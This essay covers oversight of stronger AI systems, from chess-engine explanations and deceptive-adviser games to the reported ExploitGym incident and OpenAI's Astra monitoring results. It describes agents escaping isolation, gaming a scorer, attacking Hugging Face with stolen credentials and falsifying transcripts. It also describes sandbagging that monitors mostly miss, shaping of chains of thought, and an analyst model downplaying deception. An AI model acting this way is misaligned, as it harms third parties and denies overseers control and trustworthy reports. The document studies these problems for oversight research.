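Suppose the pawn motif correctly classifies all eight positives, all eight negatives and only one of the eight nearby negatives. That is 17 of 24 positions, or 71%, but its score is 12.5%.

When Press and Golubev simply asked the models for motifs, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored only 3.1% on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only 6.2%. One of Fable 5's motifs checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. It fitted the examples but was also true of every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

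Their own method, BinProp, first builds a collection of general motifs, which a language model proposes one at a time. It counts how often each motif is true in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap between these two percentages is more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely repeat one it already has. To explain a particular move, it picks motifs that have a large gap and fit the example positions.

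The method raised Fable 5's score to 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 20.5%. The other six models also improved, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. In Go, the method raised every model's score, but in draughts it lowered Fable 5's from 35.5% to 24.1%.

Even the best of these chess scores is low. A rule that returned true or false at random would be right on about half of each group, and the lowest of its three accuracies would average about 35%. Press and Golubev report that choosing the best motif for each position in hindsight, from all eight models' selections, gives 66.0%, but choosing the best of 24 random rules the same way would give about 60%. The 66.0% figure therefore doesn't show that the models had found good explanations and failed to select them.

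A separate experiment gives better evidence that the motifs contain some chess knowledge. Press and Golubev drew many sets of ten motifs from the four strongest runs and used each set to build a simple evaluator for choosing the better of two continuations. Evaluators built from sets with higher generalization scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. Random rules would not produce this correlation. The experiment still doesn't show that a person would choose better moves after reading the motifs, because a program applied them.

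### What the titled players judged

Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to compare explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same model, one produced by BinProp and one by simply asking the model. The players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was stronger. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the true preference could be even.

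On questions where every player gave the same answer, the figure rises to 74.6%, with an interval from 48.4% to 94.7%. Pairs of players who saw the same question agreed 63% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from guessing. Experts may differ about what makes a good explanation.

The players also read something slightly different from the code that the test scored. A program listed the facts on the board that had made the code return true, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the list as text. This study is therefore about persuasion, and it didn't ask the players to use the explanations on new positions.

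Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. The score cannot measure this because the test uses only the engine's moves and evaluations.

The same limit applies to their analysis of AlphaGo's Move 37. They compared the move with KataGo's top three alternatives and found three BinProp motifs that held after Move 37 but not after the others. This may help a player see what the move achieves. But only the move came from AlphaGo, so the comparison can't show why AlphaGo chose it. To learn that, researchers would need to alter the program's internal activity, as was done with the g2 pawn in a Leela network. A language model's explanation of its own move would need a similar check, since its written steps may not have produced the answer.

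### Advisers who may be lying

Press and Golubev's explanations came from a method intended to help, but a person who takes advice from a stronger player may not be able to assume the advice is meant to help. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed studying this problem with chess programs. A player would get advice from a much stronger program without knowing whether it was designed to help the player win or make the player lose. Deceptive advisers would be common enough that always ignoring the advice would be better than always following it.

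The main thing to measure would be how low the chance that an adviser is friendly can fall before players do best to ignore the advice. A threshold of 40% would be a worse result than one of 20%. To test whether the advice mattered at all, players could choose a move before hearing it, then either keep that move or switch to one the adviser suggested.

Miller and colleagues expected both kinds of adviser to struggle. A deceptive adviser has to suggest moves that look good but fail several moves later, so it needs to know what looks good to a person. A friendly adviser can't always suggest the strongest move, because strong moves sometimes look absurd, and it may have to choose a weaker one that the player will trust. It also can't prove its good intentions by what it says, because a deceptive adviser can say the same things.

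### Deception Chess

Two years later, members of the online forum LessWrong tried a version with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. Alex, a player at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US rating scale, faced the program Komodo 12, which Zane put at 1200 to 1300. Three advisers at about 1500 to 1600, including Zane, discussed the moves with Alex in writing, without using chess engines. Zane gave honest advice, while the other two tried to make Alex lose. Alex knew he was being deceived, but not by whom.

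Alex won. He also finished the game 70% confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser.

Alex's 21st move shows that the quality of a reason can have little to do with the quality of the advice. Zane recommended moving the queen to d5. One of the deceivers privately thought this was the best move, so he or she invented a vague worry that the queen might get trapped there. Alex believed it and played a quieter queen move. Engine analysis after the game showed that Black could have trapped the queen on d5, so the invented reason was correct and Zane's honest advice was a mistake. Nine moves later, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, and Alex refused because the suggestion looked suspicious.

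*Deception Chess* also includes the players' comments. Alex said he had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and had found it much easier to compare suggestions than to think of good moves himself. This is some evidence that people can check work they couldn't have done. But the deceiver he trusted had planned to give good advice at first and betray him later, and Komodo's position collapsed before that happened. The game therefore didn't test whether Alex could detect the most important kind of lie, one told by an adviser who had already earned his trust.

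The gap was wider in the second game. Max, who was new to chess, played Black against the weaker Komodo 10. His three advisers were rated about 1900 on the site Chess.com, and two of them were again deceivers. On move 22, one of the deceivers told Max to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder, but time was short and Max took the rook. White took his queen and went on to win.

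Max said afterwards that he had been sure this deceiver was lying, though he hadn't realised there were two. If he already suspected this when he took the rook, the suspicion didn't protect him. The advisers found they couldn't discuss lines of more than a move or two with him, so they had to argue from general principles, and the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions. An honest adviser's main advantage is that true analysis holds up when checked, which doesn't help if the other person can't check it.

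The weaker player won when the skill gap was smaller and lost when it was larger, but two games are too few to establish a trend, and Zane never organised a third. Max also misunderstood chess notation more than once and worried constantly about the clock. Zane treated these problems partly as flaws in the experiment. One reader disagreed, arguing that people who rely on experts are confused and short of time, so a good experiment should include both. That seems right, but it doesn't help separate the effect of the skill gap from that of the clock.

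### Following a line too far

Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, gave LessWrong readers single positions instead of whole games, and played both the honest and the deceptive adviser himself. In one position, where readers could question the advisers, one recommended pushing White's h-pawn one square and the other recommended pushing it two.

A reader who rated himself at about 1450 on Chess.com asked several careful questions but ended up 75% confident in the dishonest adviser, who recommended the two-square move. An engine evaluated White as about two pawns behind after that move and about two pawns ahead after the honest adviser's move. The dishonest adviser had claimed that one of Black's replies failed because White would win material. White does win material in that line, but Black gets the better position. The reader said he would never have found this in a real game, and even after playing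 the line out he couldn't see why Black was winning.

Willis pointed out that the reader never asked the honest adviser about that reply, and that asking would have exposed the disagreement. The reader agreed and thought he would have needed at least two more questions. To benefit from an honest second opinion, the weaker player has to know which claim to ask about.

In the other position, the same reader and two stronger ones, rated about 1900 and 2100 on different scales, could only read a prepared debate. All three chose the weaker of the two suggested moves. Willis admitted that the moves were close in strength, so this is a poor test of deception. The 1450-rated reader at first trusted the honest adviser, then found a good move that its analysis had missed. The move would have strengthened the adviser's case, but he took the omission as a sign of dishonesty and switched sides.

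### When results can replace reasons

People often follow advice without understanding the reasons for it, because they can see how it turns out. This is easy to arrange in chess. A reader of the original Deception Chess proposal suggested that the advisers could play out the rest of the game against each other, with the player copying whichever move won most often. A deceiver could win these trial games only by finding good moves. Zane ruled this out because he wanted to model decisions that people can't test first, such as whether to act on a very capable AI system's plan for making AI safe. Another reader replied that the rule is hard to enforce, because two advisers who argue about a line move by move are already playing it out.

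A player can also use a record of past games to judge whether an adviser is friendly or deceptive, even without understanding the advice. Suppose the player wins 75% of games with a friendly adviser and 25% with a deceptive one. One win multiplies the odds that the adviser is friendly by only 3, but seven wins in ten games multiply them by 81.

This calculation assumes that the adviser behaves the same way in every game. An adviser who cares most about the eleventh game could help in the first ten. Miller and colleagues illustrate the danger with a game in which a player opens two doors, one after the other, and an adviser suggests a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. If friendly advisers are common enough, a friendly one can show that it is friendly by pointing to the great prize first. A deceptive adviser would never do that,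 because the trust it gained would be worth less than the prize it gave away. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the second suggestion.

In a variant of this game, one of the empty doors hides a trap that works only if the player opens that door second. If the trap does much more harm than the great prize does good, a deceptive adviser will give away the prize to win the player's trust, so a good first result no longer proves that the adviser is friendly. With 100 doors and invented values of 10 for the great prize, 2 for the small one and −50 for the trap, a player who has found the great prize should follow the second suggestion only if the adviser is more than about 95% likely to be friendly. Otherwise, picking one of the remaining doors at random is safer.

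So a person can judge advice by its results instead of its reasons when the results come quickly, when the person can recognise a bad one, and when no single bad result outweighs all the good ones. A club player who follows an engine's opening advice for a season meets all three conditions, since a lost game does little harm. Miller and colleagues give an even easier case, in which the adviser suggests an input to a mathematical function and the player can work out the output, so a deceptive adviser can only waste a little of the player's time. Someone who has to make one irreversible decision on a stronger system's advice can't rely on results in this way and would have to judge the reasons.

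Researchers could study the question about advice properly and fairly cheaply, because programs could now act as the advisers. Several hundred players could each play some games alone, some with an honest adviser and some with an adviser who might or might not be honest. The games would cover several gaps in strength between player and adviser, with no trial games beforehand. If players with uncertain advisers still scored better than they did alone when the gap was very large, that would show people have some ability to use advice they can't fully check. If their scores fell below their unaided level as the gap grew, the results would show roughly how large a gap they can handle. To test explanations, researchers could show one group the engine's moves with BinProp's motifs and another group the moves alone, then ask both groups to choose moves in new positions.

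## Whether inspection and monitoring can help when a system runs faster than people

A chess player can take time to consider an adviser's suggestion, but an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use other software) acts on its own and may finish before anyone has looked at what it is doing. People often call such systems too fast to oversee, and "fast" can mean at least three things.

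A system may take more steps per second than a person, as Stockfish does when it examines millions of positions while a grandmaster considers one. An operator may run many copies at once that together produce more than any team could read, even if no single copy is quick. Or the system may finish an action before a person can notice and respond.

Processor speed is a poor measure of how well a system reasons in a given time, how many copies of it run, or how long its actions take. AlphaZero went unbeaten in 2017 against Stockfish, which searched positions far faster, because each step of AlphaZero's search did more. The number of copies depends on how many machines the operator can pay for. The time an action takes often depends on something outside the computer. An agent on a fast chip may wait hours for a person to approve its request, while an agent on a slow chip can delete a database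 in a second if it already has the password.

| Kind of speed | Oversight it defeats | Oversight that still works |
|---|---|---|
| More steps per second | Following each step live | Saving the network and studying it, or replaying a finished game |
| Many copies at once | Reading everything | Reading samples, or searching the records by computer |
| Action completed before a person responds | Stopping the action once it has begun | Limits set beforehand and automatic stops |

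The number of steps per second hardly matters to someone who can study a system afterwards. Researchers can spend months on a single pass through a Leela network, or replay a lost game as often as they like. But studying a deleted database's last moments doesn't bring it back, so for actions that nobody can undo, oversight has to work in time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done

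### 1,200 agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a computer security benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so the task was impossible for many agents.

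METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages in software they all shared. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

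The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scoring didn't check how an agent had obtained a flag, so they could have submitted these and earned a perfect score without solving any of the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

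On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. At about 04:40 UTC the next morning, it got files from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of other agents joined in, and at about 16:00 one of them ran its own code on the servers. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July.

The eleven hours between the first stolen files and the first code on the servers were long enough for people to step in, provided something alerted them. OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when agents' heavy use of the same shared software caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, investigated, and switched to a fresh installation, which wiped the messages that agents had left on the old one. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

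### How long the reading takes

One person reading 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would need 583 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work. The agents posted them over roughly 120 hours, so keeping up would have required five people reading at all times, or about 15 people working in shifts. That is expensive, but a large company could do it.

Those 30 seconds are an optimistic estimate, though, because about 6,000 of the items were files, and METR found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. The agents' transcripts were also far longer than their messages. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many running to several million tokens. If each held just one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. Before the attack, nobody would have known whose transcripts to read among the tens of thousands of agents.

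An automatic monitor can read every message, but even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work for people. Suppose a monitor checks 70,000 harmless messages and wrongly flags 1% of them, raising 700 false alarms. If a person needs half an hour to rule each one out, the alarms take 350 hours, which is 60% of the time a person would have needed to read every message.

If 70 of the messages belong to an attack and the monitor catches 90% of them, it raises 63 real alarms and 699 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are real. Staff who see so many false alarms may start to dismiss alarms quickly, including the real ones.

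The message board would have been easier to monitor, because most of what agents posted there was about cheating, and a random sample of 20 messages would have exposed it. False alarms are a much bigger problem in ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless. One remedy is to judge each agent's whole record instead of each message. With 1,200 harmless agents and the same 1% rate, there would be only 12 false alarms, but monitors would catch a cheating agent later than if they had acted on its first suspicious message.

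### What investigators could establish afterwards

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They built a detailed timeline and worked out which agents coordinated the others. To check that their records were nearly complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They estimate that the agents in their collection posted well over 95% of the messages.

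The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, so the investigators could also see what reasons the agents had written down. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but argued that it would help the group. (Whether such text gives the real reason for an action is a separate question, as experiments on written steps have shown.)

They were less sure of the record itself. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but a thorough falsification might leave no evidence. A chess replay doesn't have this weakness, because a chess program can't edit the record of moves.

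The investigators also couldn't experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and it accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. The investigators could read what its agents had done, but they couldn't remove one message from an agent's history and run it again to see whether it still joined the attack. That kind of experiment has produced the best evidence of how chess networks choose their moves.

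They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done anything worse. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could redact what they wrote, although METR reports that any redactions important to its conclusions are marked in the text. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

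### Monitors that work at the system's speed

Automatic monitors could shorten the time it takes to notice a problem from weeks to minutes. A monitor can read an agent's chain of thought, actions or internal activity, and an operator can run a copy for every agent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that examines the model's chain of thought, actions and conversation together. If it detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of holding each action for approval, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges.

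OpenAI tested several monitors by instructing Astra to misbehave and counting how often they noticed.

| What Astra did on instruction | What the monitor saw | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy server | Everything | 100% |
| Secretly solved a hard mathematics problem during a coding task | Everything | 100% |
| Gave wrong answers on purpose, and hid it | Chain of thought only | Below 11% |
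| Wrote poor code on purpose, and hid it | Everything | 2.1% |

The monitors in the table also differ in design. OpenAI built some for a single test, and the one in the last row is the first layer of the system it uses in practice. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an attack is visible in the model's actions, while deliberate failure looks like an honest mistake. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to underperform. Someone who saw only the lower score would have concluded that the model knew less.

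Detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates. To combine the two, OpenAI uses a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = share of bad cases flagged × share of harmless cases left alone

A monitor's score is the share of bad cases it catches minus the share of harmless cases it flags, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases with 1% false alarms scores 0.89, and so does one that catches 99% with 10% false alarms. On 70,000 harmless messages, the monitor with the 1% rate would raise 700 false alarms and the other 7,000, so monitors with equal scores can differ tenfold in how much work they create for people.

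Another experiment gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate in more ordinary work. OpenAI had Astra redo, in a simulation, the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's own staff. The monitor flagged 34 of them as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object. Even if all 34 were mistakes, the false-alarm rate for serious flags would be 0.063%, a sixteenth of the rate in the worked example. But the experiment doesn't show how many serious cases the monitor missed. The monitor also raised minor flags on 13.6% of the tasks, or more than 7,000, so operators can keep the urgent alarms manageable only by letting most flags wait.

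Monitoring internal activity can be quicker still. For some high-risk uses, OpenAI trains small classifiers on Astra's internal activity to recognise when the model may be about to produce harmful content. These classifiers are related to the probes that researchers use on chess networks. If a classifier fires, the system stops sending text to the user while a second check decides whether the content is harmful. Some false alarms are acceptable because each one causes only a short wait. When the harm lies in the text itself, the pause also lets the second check finish before the harm could happen.

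### Who checks the monitor

If people can't read the agents' records, they can't check most of a monitor's verdicts either. They have to trust the monitor, which is usually another AI model.

The Hugging Face investigation had this problem. METR used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the transcripts, spending about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

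These analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it an innocent description. The first analyst did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

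About 5% of the agents in the attack had themselves been running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR didn't catch its analysts lying but can't rule it out. METR's estimate of how many agents had shown interest in tampering with their transcripts also depended on how it worded the question to its classifier. The estimate was at least 20% with a strict version of the question and around 50% with earlier, looser versions.

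Random spot checks by people can reveal a monitor that fails often, but they are bad at finding one that fails on rare events. Suppose, as before, that 70,000 messages include 70 bad ones and that the monitor misses half of those. A person who reads 300 unflagged messages at random has only a 14% chance of finding any of the 35 it missed. For a 95% chance, the person would have to read about 6,000, which would take 50 hours.

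Planting known cases is more efficient because testers can produce as many as they like. OpenAI's detection rates come from such tests. Like faults planted in a network, requested misbehaviour may be easier to spot than misbehaviour that arises by itself. It may also be harder to spot, because in some tests OpenAI also instructed Astra to avoid detection.

A monitor that catches half of all attacks is worth having, but a lack of alerts is a poor reason to let a powerful system run unattended.

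### OpenAI's warning about Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced the same day that one of these sources of evidence had weakened. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", meaning that a monitor is less able to detect what the model is doing. The largest decline was in what the model's chain of thought reveals.

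Most of the decline occurred because Astra writes much shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, and sometimes none at all, so the monitor has less to read. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap narrowed, though it remained in a few tests. In one of these, a hint changed Astra's answers to health questions, but in its written reasoning Astra gave a different justification that looked independent of the hint.

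Astra can also reason more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it competition mathematics problems and made it answer at once. Astra could solve about half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve about half of those that take a person 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the figure is even roughly right, a model can now do a great deal of reasoning that only interpretability could reveal, as with a chess network that picks its move in a single pass.

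The other change is that models have gained more control over what they write in their chains of thought. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in these chains, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of about a thousand tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning text at will can produce text that misleads a reader. OpenAI doesn't know why this ability grew, and says it is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the chains during training.

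OpenAI notes that the worst results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests. It also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. The mathematics test in the table supports this, because the problems were too hard for Astra to solve without writing out steps, and the monitor always found the steps.

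These caveats are reasonable, but the alignment tests are less reassuring than they look. They measure how Astra behaved, and its reasoning often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tested Astra independently, found such remarks in 41–51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

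A 2025 paper had already called reading chains of thought valuable but "fragile", and Gizmodo points out that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues helped write it. OpenAI now says that it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is well behaved, and it is looking into monitoring internal activity as an alternative. Monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better in most of the sabotage tests, so people could still detect some attacks without the text. Losing it would matter most in cases like deliberate underperformance, where the actions look innocent.

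### What stock exchanges do without understanding

For decades, machines have acted faster than people in financial markets, which rely heavily on rules that work even when nobody understands what is happening.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company began using an automatic program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. The contracts' price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, and the Dow Jones index was about 9% below its previous close at its lowest point. A few shares in large companies sold for a cent each.

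At 2:45 p.m., a safeguard at the futures exchange detected that further sales might set off a cascade and stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. The safeguard acted without determining why the price was falling. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and economists have argued about it since.

Markets now use three kinds of rule. Limits stop a share from trading outside a band around its recent price. Delays reduce the advantage of speed. The American exchange IEX, for example, sends orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which holds them up by 350 millionths of a second. Stops halt the whole market. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

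OpenAI introduced a similar stop after the Hugging Face incident. When its monitoring detects concerning activity, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported this as an immediate halt, but OpenAI's wording leaves the pause to people. Pausing by default is useful because staff need to understand what an agent is doing only if they want to let it continue.

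If this rule had been in force on 11 July, and the monitoring had detected the first theft of files at 04:40, the pause would have come by about 05:40. That would have been too late to stop the first theft, but before most of the agents joined in and some ten hours before one of them ran code on Hugging Face's servers. A pause within an hour is fast enough to interrupt a campaign that lasts days, but too slow to stop an action that takes a second.

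Automatically stopping a fast system can cause problems of its own. On 24 August 2015, price limits triggered nearly 1,300 trading halts in American shares and funds, and the halts made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock market after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and critics said it made investors rush to sell before trading stopped. The authorities suspended the rule that week.

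Monitoring also has other drawbacks for AI developers. A half-hour pause for each of the 700 false alarms in the worked example adds up to 350 hours of lost work, and more if one alarm stops many agents. Monitoring every agent also takes significant computing power, according to OpenAI. Blocks can hinder safety work too. When METR's investigators began using GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack, automatic filters against cyberattacks interfered with their analysis until OpenAI switched the filters off.

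The comparison with markets fails in two ways. First, exchanges can reverse some of the damage. After the 2010 crash they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but a stolen file can't be made secret again. Second, an exchange handles every order in its market, so trading there stops when the exchange does. A limit works only if every action has to pass through it, and OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, found a route out through software that OpenAI had provided for another purpose.

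Clear instructions can make such barriers necessary less often but can't replace them. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises where it could attack outside targets. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Even at the lower rate, tens of thousands of agents would still carry out dozens of attacks.

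Developers could measure how much monitoring helps by running unannounced drills. An outside group would plant harmless imitations of attacks in the ordinary work of real agents without telling the staff on duty. It would record how long people and monitors took to notice each one, decide what to do and stop it, and count the false alarms staff handled during the same weeks. The drills should include slow campaigns by many agents, single actions that finish in seconds, and deliberate underperformance, and the monitor should see the chain of thought in only some of them. If staff still stopped the slow campaigns in time with ten times as many agents running, the number of copies would not by itself put a system beyond oversight. For actions that finish in seconds, the drills would mostly test the limits developers had set in advance.
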